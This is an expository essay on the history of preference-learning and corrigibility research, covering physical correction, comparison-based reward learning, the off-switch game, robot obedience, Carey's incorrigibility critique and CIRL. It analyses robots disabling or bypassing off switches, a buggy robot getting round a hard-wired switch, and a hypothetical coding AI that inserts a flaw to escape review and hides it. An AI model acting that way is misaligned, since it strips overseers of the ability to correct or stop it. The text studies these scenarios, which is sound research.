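Bajcsy and colleagues pointed out that this rule already existed. It matches the online form of maximum margin planning, a method from 2006, if the bent path is treated as a new demonstration. It also matches coactive learning, from 2015, in which a person improves one point on the robot's path. Their contribution was to derive the rule from a model that treats a person's pushes as noisily rational, and to apply it during the task instead of afterwards.

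Ten people from the Berkeley community, all with technical backgrounds, tested the method on a seven-jointed arm. Their three tasks were to make the robot keep a cup upright, carry it closer to the table, and steer it away from a laptop. Each person tried every task twice with the learning robot and twice with ordinary impedance control. With the learning robot, they used less force and spent less time pushing, and its motion came closer to the desired one (p < 0.0001 for all three). Their rating of how well the robot understood them rose from 1.7 to 5.1 on a seven-point scale, but they did not find it any more predictable.

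Bajcsy and colleagues chose the correct motion themselves, showed it to the participants beforehand, and told the robot which two features mattered in each task. The study therefore does not show that the robot can discover what people privately want. These limits are normal for an early robotics experiment, and nothing in the design concerns a machine that might resist correction.

The paper doesn't mention value alignment or advanced AI. Its 22 references include neither Bostrom nor the CIRL paper, which Dragan had co-written the year before. Open Philanthropy was one of the funders, and the center announced the paper in *Anca Dragan Publishes "Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction"* (2017). Evidently, researchers could get money and publicity from people worried about AI without writing about that worry. Four years later, the same four researchers returned to the subject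 of a robot working next to a person in *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021).

### Learning from comparisons

A person can't always push a robot toward what she wants or demonstrate it. Few people can demonstrate an aggressive driving maneuver safely, and most would struggle to rate one from 1 to 10. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, showed people two motions and asked which they preferred. If the reward is again a weighted sum of features, with weights w, a noisily rational person picks motion A over motion B with probability

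exp(w · Φ(A)) / [exp(w · Φ(A)) + exp(w · Φ(B))].

Each answer makes some sets of weights more probable and others less. Without noise, an answer would rule out every set of weights that gives the rejected motion the higher score. If the score is a weighted sum of features, this amounts to a flat cut through the space of possible weights.

A single answer reveals little, so the choice of question matters. Sadigh and colleagues had the system generate its own pairs of motions and pick the pair whose answer should remove the largest volume of possible weights. Suppose answers are noise-free and all remaining weights are equally likely. If a question splits them into shares of 90% and 10%, its answer removes 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%, on average. An even split always removes 50%, and ten such questions would leave less than a thousandth of the original volume. Real answers are noisy, so the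 system lowers the probability of some weights instead of discarding them.

This is difficult because every motion must be physically possible for the car, in traffic that also moves. Sadigh and colleagues searched over continuous motions that obey the car's dynamics, and they proved a limit on how many questions the method needs to converge. In simulated driving, the method reached the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not create new ones. The researchers then ran a study with real people.

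This work also gave roboticists their own reasons to care about safety. In *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, the doctoral thesis that includes the method, Sadigh (2017) sought provable guarantees for systems such as partly automated cars, medical robots and household robots. Sadigh warns that a robot with an inaccurate model of people can endanger them. Sadigh also argues that people are more than disturbances to avoid, a conclusion a roboticist could reach from working on lane changes and almost exactly what Bajcsy and colleagues said about pushes.

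### Who used comparisons first

Sadigh's method resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which AI companies later used to train chatbots. In RLHF, people compare pairs of outputs, a program learns a reward function from their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the system to earn a high reward. Sadigh and colleagues also learned a reward function from people's comparisons, so their work can fairly be called an early relative of RLHF, though they were not the first to learn from comparisons.

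Riad Akrour and colleagues published *Preference-Based Policy Learning* in 2011, and in 2012 Aaron Wilson and colleagues used comparisons between motions to learn a policy. According to Jeon and colleagues, much of this earlier research found a policy that agreed with people's answers without working out a reward function. Most methods that did recover a reward treated every answer as a strict constraint, with no allowance for mistakes. Jeon and colleagues credit a 2016 workshop paper by Rachel Holladay, Shervin Javdani, Dragan and Srinivasa with using the noisily rational model and choosing the questions actively. Sadigh's later method built questions from scratch. The formula for the noisily rational model goes back to a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons.

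The version closest to today's RLHF appeared in June 2017, a month before the conference where Sadigh presented her method. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) replaced hand-chosen features with a neural network that learns the reward from raw input. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons would take about five hours of human labor and cost around $36 at the US minimum wage. They cited the earlier work on preferences and CIRL.

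Dragan's strongest claim to priority therefore rests on the 2016 paper, which covers noisy answers and well-chosen questions but not RLHF as a whole. She wrote it with her former adviser from Carnegie Mellon, which supports the reframing view more than priority over Christiano would. Machine learning and robotics already used comparisons when alignment researchers adopted them.

### One model for many kinds of feedback

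By 2020 researchers had learned rewards from so many kinds of behavior that Jeon, Milli and Dragan looked for a common form. They proposed treating each kind as a choice from a set of options, even when the person doesn't think of herself as choosing. A "grounding" links each option to robot behavior, so the robot can calculate the option's reward. The robot then applies the noisily rational model to those rewards. The table shows how this covers the kinds of feedback they surveyed.

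| What the person does | What she could have done instead | What the robot compares |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers one of two motions | Preferred the other | The two motions |
| Demonstrates a motion | Demonstrated any other motion | All possible motions |
| Pushes the robot | Pushed it differently | The paths that different pushes would produce |
| Improves the robot's path | Left it as it was | The improved and original paths |
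| Switches the robot off | Done nothing | Staying still and carrying on |
| Gives an instruction | Given a different one | Motions that fit each instruction |
| Writes a reward function | Written a different one | Behavior under each function in the training environments |
| Rewards or punishes the robot | Done the opposite | The robot's motion and the one she expected |
| Leaves a room in a certain state | Left it in another | Past behavior that would lead to each state |

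Switching a robot off shows how this works. Suppose a robot is about to cross a rug, and crossing is worth −2 if its owner cares about the rug and 1 if she doesn't. Standing still is worth 0 either way, and beta is 1. She switches the robot off with probability 0.88 if she cares and 0.27 if she doesn't. If the robot started with even odds that she cares, being switched off raises that probability to 0.77, which the robot can use the next time it comes to a rug.

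Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had introduced this kind of feedback in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), a paper about a robot's reasons to let people switch it off. Jeon and colleagues left out whether the robot would interfere with the switch. In their model, the owner can always switch the robot off, and her doing so is one more piece of data about what she wants. This turned a corrigibility problem into a preference inference problem, as the reframing view would predict.

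Still, members of the center had produced much of the work in the table. They wrote the papers on the off switch, on learning from a designer's reward function, and on learning from the state of a room, and Dragan's group did the work on pushes. The other five kinds came from elsewhere, some of them years before the center opened. One can argue that the concern about wrong objectives led researchers to notice evidence that roboticists had overlooked, even though the mathematics for interpreting it already existed.

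Jeon and colleagues also used the model to decide which kind of feedback a robot should ask for. They ran simulations on eight grids of 25 by 25 cells, asking questions on four and testing on the other four, and averaged the results over 50 true reward functions. Demonstrations were best at the start, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. Using both led to better decisions than demonstrations alone and needed fewer questions than comparisons alone. Two earlier teams, one working on robot motion and the other on Atari games, had chosen the same order by hand.

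In a closing statement on broader impact, Jeon and colleagues wrote that alignment becomes more important as AI grows more capable. Their examples were assistive robots, self-driving cars and recommender systems. The paper's mathematics, including its definitions, does not depend on that statement.

### When people are not noisily rational

All of these methods depend on the noisily rational model, and the main technical objection is that people don't behave that way. Jeon and colleagues, like Ziebart and colleagues before them, justified the model by maximum entropy, assuming we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best option on average. But psychologists and economists know more than that about how people err. People discount the future too steeply, overestimate their control over chance events and misjudge how objects move. These errors are systematic, so they don't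 average out as the robot collects more data.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested what happens when a robot ignores such errors. In one example, a person looks at most four steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward because she can't see a larger one further away. A robot that assumes noisy rationality infers that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the distant one. In simulations, wrongly assuming noisy rationality harmed the robot's inference far more than the differences between kinds of irrationality did. Some kinds even made the person's rewards easier to infer, as long as the robot knew which kind it was observing.

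The robot can also be wrong about which options the person had. Jeon and colleagues warned that when a choice is implicit, the robot has to guess what else the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) addresses that problem, and its acknowledgments include colleagues at the center.

No human model will be perfect, so it matters how much damage a small error does. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved a discouraging result and a more hopeful one. They measured the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model gives each action the same probability as the person does and grows as the two differ.

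The discouraging theorem covers any task with continuous actions, any assumed human model and any set of observed actions. However small an error we allow in the model, there is a possible person who differs from the model by no more than that, but whose true reward weights are so far from the ones the robot infers that the squared distance is more than half the largest possible. This holds even if every action the robot saw was the person's most likely one.

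The proof gives this imaginary person a quirk. In one example, she picks a number between 0 and 1, and the robot tries to infer a reward parameter, also between 0 and 1, from her pick. She behaves exactly as the model predicts unless the parameter is below 0.001, in which case a small range of numbers around the one she picked becomes a billion times more attractive to her. If the range is narrow enough, her overall behavior barely changes. Anyone who knew about the quirk would conclude from her pick that the parameter is below 0.001, but the robot doesn't know about it and may infer something entirely different. Hong and colleagues acknowledged that real people are unlikely to have quirks at exactly the actions a robot observes.

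Their more hopeful theorem excludes such cases. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downward, by at least some amount c, as the reward weights change. Roughly, this means that a person who already prefers chocolate to vanilla never switches to vanilla because chocolate has become more rewarding. If both the real person and the model meet this condition, then

average squared error in the reward weights ≤ (2/c) × average error in the human model.

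If c is 1 and the model error is 0.02, the squared error is at most 0.04. Halving the model error halves that limit, so better human models are worth having. We could not assume this from the discouraging theorem.

The guarantee can still be very loose. When a person misjudges how the world responds to her actions, Hong and colleagues showed that the error in the human model is at most 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) / (1 − γ)² times her misjudgment, where γ is the discount factor. With five actions, a largest reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the multiplier is 1,000. At 0.99 it is 100,000. A modest misjudgment could therefore make the bound useless in tasks where distant rewards matter, even if the actual error is small. Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation problem that violates the condition, and they set aside the older problem that many reward functions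 can explain the same behavior.

Hong and colleagues' experiments were more encouraging than their bounds. In grid worlds with simulated people who were shortsighted or overconfident, small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward. They then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the ten players' combined data, then gradually shifted the robot's human model from near-perfect play toward that imitation. The inferred position of the pad grew more accurate as the model improved, with no sudden failures.

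That test made improvement easier than it would be in practice. Each intermediate model mixed near-perfect play with the correct answer, but a researcher who corrects one bias in a human model may leave others in place or make them worse. Ten people playing one game also can't show how often real behavior meets the condition.

Hong and colleagues put reward inference "at the center of value alignment" and warned that without guarantees an agent might do something catastrophic. But in one of their practical examples, a robot arm infers the wrong goal because its operator doesn't know the controls and steers it badly. Dragan had worked on this problem at Carnegie Mellon, and roboticists would need to solve it even if AI never became dangerous.

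The same difficulty now affects language models. Knox (2025) explained in the abstract of a May talk, *Building RLHF around psychological models of human preference*, that RLHF algorithms also depend on what is in effect a psychological model of humans. Researchers were still studying how accurate such models were. In the abstract of an undated talk, *Lessons from aligning robots to human preferences*, Dragan argued that the reward models behind large AI systems fail to capture people's values partly because they misinterpret human feedback, and she looked to robotics for lessons on how to learn better ones.

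## The view that the papers brought in concerns about advanced AI

"The Off-Switch Game," a paper that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell released in November 2016, is the best evidence for the view that the papers brought in concerns about advanced AI. It examines whether a robot would disable its own off switch, which no robot at the time could have planned to do. A robot arm that misreads its operator, by contrast, is a problem for roboticists whether or not they share Bostrom's concerns.

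### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016; presented at a major AI conference the next year) addressed a dispute that people had so far conducted mostly in words. Some held that a machine has no reason to resist its off switch unless someone programs it to preserve itself. Russell answered that a machine told to fetch coffee has such a reason, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is dead.

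The game has one person, one robot and one action that the robot could take. The action is worth U to the person. She knows U, while the robot has only a set of probabilities for it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- act at once, bypassing her;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- defer, which means that it announces the action and waits for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

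The robot's goal is to get the best result for her, so the two always receive the same score.

A rational person allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative. Deferring to her therefore yields U or 0, whichever is larger. If E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs, acting is worth E[U], switching off is worth 0, and deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never below U and never below 0,

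E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Deferring to a rational person is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether U is positive or negative.

Suppose a household robot is about to throw out a pile of old papers. Throwing them out is worth +10 to the owner if they are rubbish and −12 if she needs them, and the robot considers the two cases equally likely. Acting on its own is worth (10 − 12)/2, or −1, on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. The robot does best by deferring to the owner and leaving its off switch alone, which is worth (10 + 0)/2, or 5, because she stops it if she needs the papers.

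This works only because her decision depends on U. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, waiting would halve the value of the action, and the robot would do better to pick the best option itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built the model to capture this difference between a person switching the robot off and a random failure.

They also pointed out that the result mirrors an established theorem, that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. This parallel gives the reframing view some support, but the game also assumes that a robot that acts at once has removed the person's chance to stop it. Nothing in robotics in 2016 called for that assumption, because an ordinary robot that doesn't ask can still be stopped with its emergency button. The game therefore goes beyond the familiar HRI question of whether a robot should ask before it acts, though a defender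 of the reframing view could argue that it is only about that question. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also suggested that, at the extreme, the two players could stand for "the human race and the sum total of all AI systems".

### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose the owner makes the wrong decision 10% of the time. If the papers are rubbish, she allows the action with probability 0.9, for an average gain of 9. If she needs them, she wrongly allows it with probability 0.1, for an average loss of 1.2. If the two cases are equally likely, deferring is worth (9 − 1.2)/2, or 3.9. That is less than 5 but still far better than acting or switching off.

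The picture changes as the robot grows surer that the papers are rubbish.

| Robot's probability that U is +10 | Act | Defer to a rational person | Defer to a person who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | 5.00 | 3.90 |
| 90% | 7.80 | 9.00 | 7.98 |
| 99% | 9.78 | 9.90 | 8.90 |
| 100% | 10.00 | 10.00 | 9.00 |

If the person sometimes errs, the robot stops deferring once it is more than about 92% sure that its action is good. A robot that is certain the action is worth +10 gets 10 by acting and an average of only 9 by asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if a robot is certain of an action's utility, deferring is optimal only if the person is rational.

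Some accounts overstate this. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that funds Hadfield-Menell, writes in its *Community Perspective* profile of him that the only solution is to convince the AI that the person is perfectly rational. But the robot in the table's top row defers to a person who makes mistakes, because it is uncertain enough to need her input.

A flat error rate is a simplification. In the paper the person is noisily rational, so she errs less when more is at stake:

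P(she allows the action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−beta × U)).

With beta at 0.2, she errs 12% of the time when U is +10 and 8% of the time when U is −12. Deferring at even odds again has an expected value of 3.9.

For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the paper gives the gain from deferring, compared with the better of the other two options, as

gain = σ² × (her average sensitivity to U) − |μ| × P(she overrules the robot's best guess).

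Her sensitivity is how quickly she becomes more likely to allow the action as U rises. A person who decides by tossing a coin has no sensitivity, so if μ is 4, deferring to her loses 4 × 0.5, or 2. The paper's example is a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of when to stop it, so it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

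*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which grew out of a workshop in the AI-risk community, dropped the assumptions of a bell curve and a noisily rational person as unrealistic. It found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics, for any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes.

In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot served its customers best when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty than that made it more willing to defer but less useful, and its usefulness fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from. Hadfield-Menell later gave the Future of Life Institute the example of Clippy, the animated paperclip in Microsoft Word. Clippy always went away when people told it to, but they hated it because it kept asking. He expected the market to push companies away from systems that defer too much, even if deferring too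 little could be far worse.

### What the researchers said about their motives

In the same 2018 podcast, less than a year after the conference, Hadfield-Menell called the paper an analysis of "a simple model of an existential risk setting." But he presented inverse reward design, which came out a few months after the conference, as a step away from very powerful systems and toward tools that cope with designers' mistakes. He would have had little reason to draw that distinction if he had been relabeling ordinary robotics for an audience interested in AI risk.

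In 2021 Hadfield-Menell gave AXRP a fuller account of the paper's origins. Nate Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two colleagues, all from the AI-risk community, had tried in 2015 to design an agent that would let people switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and his coauthors wanted to translate some of that group's ideas into an assistance game. Russell also kept hearing from other AI researchers that people could simply turn off a dangerous machine, and the paper was partly meant to change their minds. When the interviewer asked whether it had, Hadfield-Menell replied "Not really", explaining that the people he was arguing with had moved on to other subjects. He named Rodney Brooks, one of the best-known roboticists, as a critic worth reading.

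The paper itself supports this account, so we don't have to rely on anyone's memory to know that the problem came from outside robotics. It opens with Alan Turing's 1951 warning about machines that think better than we do, cites the public debates, and describes its model as similar in spirit to the one by Soares and his colleagues.

Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that one idea behind CIRL could not have passed peer review in 2015. That is harder to check, though the interviewer said he hadn't found the idea in the paper. Hadfield-Menell also recalled that existential risk was close to taboo among AI researchers at the time. Yet reviewers accepted *The Off-Switch Game*, which included Turing's warning, for a conference in 2017. The taboo either faded within two years or was weaker than he remembered.

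Dragan's recollections are more mixed. In *Optimized Misalignment*, a short talk to alignment researchers, Dragan (2023) described her work on robots as "an excuse to do alignment in the near term". This fits the import view, since it makes robotics a means to alignment. But she had just said that robots needed to be aligned, which is a reason from within robotics. She also said that she hadn't worried about objectives early in her career, because everyone knew what the robots were supposed to do and the robots still dropped things and bumped into obstacles. She became concerned at Berkeley, when AI in general was getting much better at optimizing whatever objective people gave it.

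In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) said she started on alignment in 2015, "right off of Superintelligence", when Bostrom's paperclip example was becoming popular. She remembered watching DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol that year, and said the match had worried her. But the match took place in March 2016, when she and Russell were already teaching their course on human-compatible AI, so it may have deepened her concern but can't have started it.

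A slip of a few months is minor, but it shows how easily a tidy story can form around a memorable event. Dragan also had reason to stress different things to different listeners. She gave the 2023 talk while announcing that she would lead safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind. In her 2025 abstract for a machine learning conference, she began the story in graduate school, and even in the 2024 talk she traced her interest in human goals to her doctoral work on teleoperation. These accounts are compatible if she found the question in robotics and progress elsewhere in AI made it urgent. The best evidence is still her January 2017 interview, two months after the off-switch paper, which shows that she already had this kind of problem in mind.

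### Should a robot follow orders?

The off-switch game lasts one round, and the robot's beliefs are fixed in advance. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot that uses a person's orders over many rounds to learn what she wants. In each round she orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. She is noisily rational, and the reward is a weighted sum of features whose weights only she knows. The paper defines "robot" in a footnote as any autonomous system.

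Milli and colleagues defined obedience as the probability that the robot follows an order, and the autonomy advantage as the reward it earns beyond what following the order would earn. A robot that always obeys therefore has an advantage of zero. They proved that the ideal robot, which correctly weighs all the evidence from past orders, never does worse on average than a robot that always obeys. They also proved that the ideal robot always obeys only if the person is rational.

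The experiments were simulations with no human participants, using ten actions and ten features. As the robot learned, it earned more reward than an obedient robot would have. It also obeyed less, until it followed only the orders that were in fact best. When the simulated person made more mistakes, the robot could improve on more of her orders, but it also learned from her more slowly.

The ideal calculation often requires too much computation, so the paper also examined a simpler robot that picks whichever weights make the person's orders most probable. This robot obeys her first order if any weights would make it the best choice, because scaling those weights up makes the order more and more probable. The ideal robot might instead conclude from its prior beliefs that she had made a mistake. A wrong beta does not harm the simpler robot, because the error only rescales its weights and leaves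 the ranking of actions the same.

Missing features do much more damage. In one of the paper's examples, three actions score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on two features. No weights make the middle action better than both others, so a robot that sees only those features treats an order to choose the middle action as a mistake. If the person also cares about noise, and only the middle action is quiet, her order is right, but the robot disobeys it from the first round. In the simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and some would have done better to obey every order. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than if they had obeyed every order.

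Milli and colleagues proposed a check based on this. The robot obeys its first ten orders and calculates how many of them it would have followed if each had been the first. A robot with the right features should have followed nearly all of them. If the number is much lower, the robot's model is probably wrong, so it keeps obeying. In simulation, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

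"Should Robots Be Obedient?" supports both views. It cites Bostrom on catastrophic threats and also Dragan and Srinivasa's work on assistive teleoperation. It discusses a car that should let its owner take over in the snow but shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident, a problem for any company that builds such a car. But Milli and colleagues also explained how their work differed from earlier teleoperation research, which had assumed that the robot should help. They asked when it should stop helping and do as it is told. Hadfield-Menell told the Future of Life Institute that the results gave a strong theoretical argument for corrigibility, because designers will almost never manage to list everything people care about.

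HRI researchers are still working on the question. *When Robots Say No* (2025), a benchmark for robots that refuse orders on ethical grounds, cites Milli and colleagues alongside research on trust in automation and on empathy in robots. The citation places their paper, which cited Bostrom, in the ordinary HRI literature, but it doesn't show how much the paper influenced the benchmark.

### When the robot is confidently wrong

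The most damaging objection came within months from Carey (2017), whose paper *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* was funded by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Carey argued that the theorems fail when a programmer has made an error, which is when people most need an off switch.

In Carey's example, the robot chooses between a safe action, worth 1 to the person, and a risky one, worth either 2 or −50 with even odds. She knows which value is correct, and the robot has to learn it from her orders. But one robot in ten has a sign error in its code. The error makes it value the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever she orders. As a result, she loses 50 in 5% of all cases, which averages to a loss of 2.5 per case. Since she can never gain more than 2, her average result is negative however she gives orders.

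An off switch doesn't help if the faulty robot decides whether to respond to it, because the robot expects more reward from carrying on. A hard-wired switch helps because the human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys. This earns her 1 from a sound robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can find a way around the switch, it does, and the losses return.

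Carey then tried to fix this with rewards. A large reward for shutting down makes even a sound robot shut down, so it never does anything useful. Carey also tried giving the robot, on shutdown, the reward it expected from continuing. This works if avoiding the switch leaves the robot slightly worse off, but fails if avoidance brings even a tiny benefit, for instance because the robot can use the switch's parts for something else.

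The earlier theorems don't cover these cases because they assume that the robot's beliefs include the truth. Carey's faulty robot gives the truth a probability of zero, so no order can raise that probability. To avoid this, designers would have to make the robot uncertain about everything that could matter, with no bugs in the code that handles the uncertainty. Carey preferred a guarantee that depends on one small, verified piece of software working.

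Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already listed wrong models as a subject for future work, and Milli and colleagues had shown the harm from missing features four months before Carey's paper. But Carey argued that checking for one kind of error leaves the robot incorrigible if it has any other kind, and gave the ten-order check as an example. That criticism holds, since a robot with the right features and a sign error could pass a check for missing features.

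By 2021 Hadfield-Menell had accepted much of the practical point. He told AXRP that a robot should simply defer, at least for a long initial period, unless its designers have done a good job of identifying what matters, as they perhaps have for self-driving cars. In that case it could weigh up whether to defer. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, reported Carey's conclusion without disputing it.

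### When the robot has nothing left to learn

A robot with a good model may also stop deferring because it learns. Suppose the robot with the old papers starts from even odds that an action is good, and its owner errs 10% of the time. If she approves the action, the odds rise to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. The table shows that the robot still does slightly better by asking. If she approves the same action again, the odds rise to 81 to 1, a probability of nearly 99%. The next time, a robot that considers only the task in front of it will not ask.

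Hadfield-Menell himself told the Future of Life Institute in 2018 that a robot that starts out with an incentive to accept oversight can be expected to lose it over time. The AXRP interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised the same point with him as an objection. Once a robot has learned everything it can from a person's behavior, her commands give it no new information. The robot is then back in the situation that Soares and his colleagues had studied, where uncertainty gives it no reason to obey.

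Hadfield-Menell answered that people's preferences may change, so there may always be more to learn; that a robot that has correctly inferred what its owner wants no longer needs an off switch; and that it is probably a mistake to build systems that become perfectly rational maximizers in the long run. The second answer is right within the model, but it assumes the inference is correct, which Carey said nobody could count on. A robot that is 99% sure for good reasons and one that is 99% sure because of a bug will both stop asking, and the owner can't tell them apart by watching. The third answer is more promising, but it gives up the original theorem's approach of deriving deference from rational maximization.

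A robot can also reach the limit of what it can learn while it is still unsure. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) examines a robot that learns from a person who acts as if the robot weren't there. Suppose one goal has a single best action, while another has two equally good ones, including that same action. The robot starts with even odds and sees a near-perfect person take the shared action. She would take it every time under the first goal and half the time under the second, so the robot's probability for the first goal rises only to 1/(1 + 0.5), or two-thirds. If the first goal is hers, no other action would have shown it better. If the robot needs a probability above two-thirds to change course, she can't correct it in that round. The paper's remedy is for her to choose her actions partly to teach the robot, and for the robot to take this into account.

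### When the robot knows something the person doesn't

In the original game, the person knows everything that matters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mentioned differences in information only to note that the robot could lack some crucial fact that the person has. A very capable machine would more often know things that the person doesn't.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues, who included Russell and were all at the center, examined this possibility in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). In their example, a person asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has either legacy code made for 1.0 or modern code made for 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth the following:

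| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on 2.0, where it is worth +2. Together they then average (−1 + 5)/4, or 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, they average (3 − 1 + 5)/4, or 1.75. No other plan does as well, so the best possible assistant sometimes acts without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational.

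Garber and colleagues proved that the AI can always defer at no loss if the person knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. Between these extremes, however, they found cases in which giving the person more information, or the AI less, makes the AI defer less. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can also reduce deference.

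The assistant bypasses her because the plan is better for her, and she would agree to it if someone explained it beforehand, so this result is less alarming than it may appear. But a person who sees an AI skip her approval can't easily tell whether it is following such a plan or has a mistaken goal. If she insists on approving everything, she gives up almost half the value in this example. The people who run such systems would face that trade-off more often as the systems came to know more than they do.

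### Whether asking is worth it

The original theorem also assumes that asking carries no penalty. At 99% confidence, the robot with the old papers gains only 0.12 by deferring even to a rational owner, so it should go ahead without asking if interrupting her would do more harm than that. Garber and colleagues credit a 2022 paper by Freedman and Gleave with showing that the original results depend on this assumption. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) includes a penalty for deferring and shows the same dependence for a robot that is certain. With a rational person, such a robot gets the better outcome whether it asks or not, so any penalty is a reason not to ask.

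Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gave two reasons why an AI might not defer to people: it might not value learning, and even if it did, it might not be certain to learn their actual preferences. The central inequality of the off-switch game rules out both possibilities by assuming a machine that maximizes expected value and expects the person's decision to reveal whether U is positive. But some theories of rational choice allow a risk-averse agent to turn down free information, and nothing guarantees that engineers will build machines that follow the standard theory. In the acknowledgments, Neth thanks the audience at one of the center's annual workshops, which suggests that the off-switch result was still open to challenge there.

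Each of these objections removes an assumption that the 2016 proof's guarantee depends on, but none shows a mistake in the proof. Engineers can treat the result as a list of conditions to check, but they can't rely on it as a safety mechanism. Hadfield-Menell took a similar view when he told AXRP that assistance games were mainly a tool for analysis. He said that building current systems as solutions to such games would not meaningfully reduce existential risk, because existing methods could not track uncertainty well enough for a system powerful enough to be a threat.

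### What the robot model left out

The off-switch game kept Bostrom's claim that a machine pursuing a goal has a reason to stop people from interfering. It left out the part that made his argument frightening, which is that the machine resists because it wants something people don't, as his paperclip machine does. The robot in the game wants whatever the person wants but doesn't know what that is, so when it bypasses her, it is trying to help. It also has no hidden plan, so the model can't represent a treacherous turn. Carey reintroduced a mistaken goal by adding a sign error to the model, and the robot was no longer guaranteed to accept being switched off.

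Philosophers have kept working on the version of the problem without a helpful robot. *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to keep their shutdown button from being pressed, or to get it pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so.

Dragan's 2024 talk suggests why the helpful but ignorant robot seemed a natural model at first. In those years she worried that a robot would enter a room to clean up, find a carefully built house of cards and knock it down. Such a robot needs more information about what people value, and preference inference can supply it. By 2024 she thought this problem had largely gone away, because a language model asked about the house of cards would answer that its owner probably cares about it.

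She now worried about a system that knows what people want but pursues something else because its training rewarded something else. She gave the example of an AI that writes software and learns to maximize how many of its code changes go into use. If it were temporarily allowed to work without review, it might insert a flaw that lets it avoid human approval later. It would also have a reason to hide what it was doing, since people would stop it if they knew. Telling this system more about human preferences would not help, because it already knows them.

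## Whether value alignment changed the mathematics of learning from people

The off-switch game is a small case of a more general model, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). On the reframing view, CIRL is little more than the variety of IRL its name suggests, an old inference problem with a more ambitious title. On the import view, researchers who asked how a machine could serve someone whose goals it doesn't know arrived at a different problem with different mathematics.

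### The game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave two reasons why inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) alone would not align a robot with a person. The first, which came from Russell, is that a robot that learns a person wants coffee should not start to want coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent aim of maximizing the person's reward and letting it learn what that involves.

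The second is that IRL assumes she performs the task efficiently, as if nobody were watching. A robot learns very little from watching her make one cup of coffee efficiently. If she wanted it to learn, she would show it where the spare coffee is and explain what happens if the pot stays on the hot plate, and the robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does. Standard IRL doesn't model this kind of teaching or the robot's questions.

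CIRL makes the person and the robot two players in one game, which consists of:

- S, the states the world can be in;
- A^H and A^R, the actions open to the person and to the robot;
- T, the probability of each next state, given the present state and both players' actions;
- Θ, the possible reward parameters, and R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), the reward that both players receive if the true parameter is θ;
- P₀, the probability of each starting state and each θ;
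- γ, the discount factor.

The game begins with a random draw of a starting state and a θ from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the person sees θ. At each step, both see the state, choose their actions, see what the other did and receive the same reward. Neither gets anything extra for teaching or learning, but the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, because a better-informed robot will earn them both more reward.

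Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that the aim was to extend the Markov decision process as little as possible, by adding a second player who doesn't know the objective. He said the coffee problem needed only a minor tweak and wasn't a serious concern. He saw a deeper problem in IRL, which assumes the person doesn't know the robot is watching.

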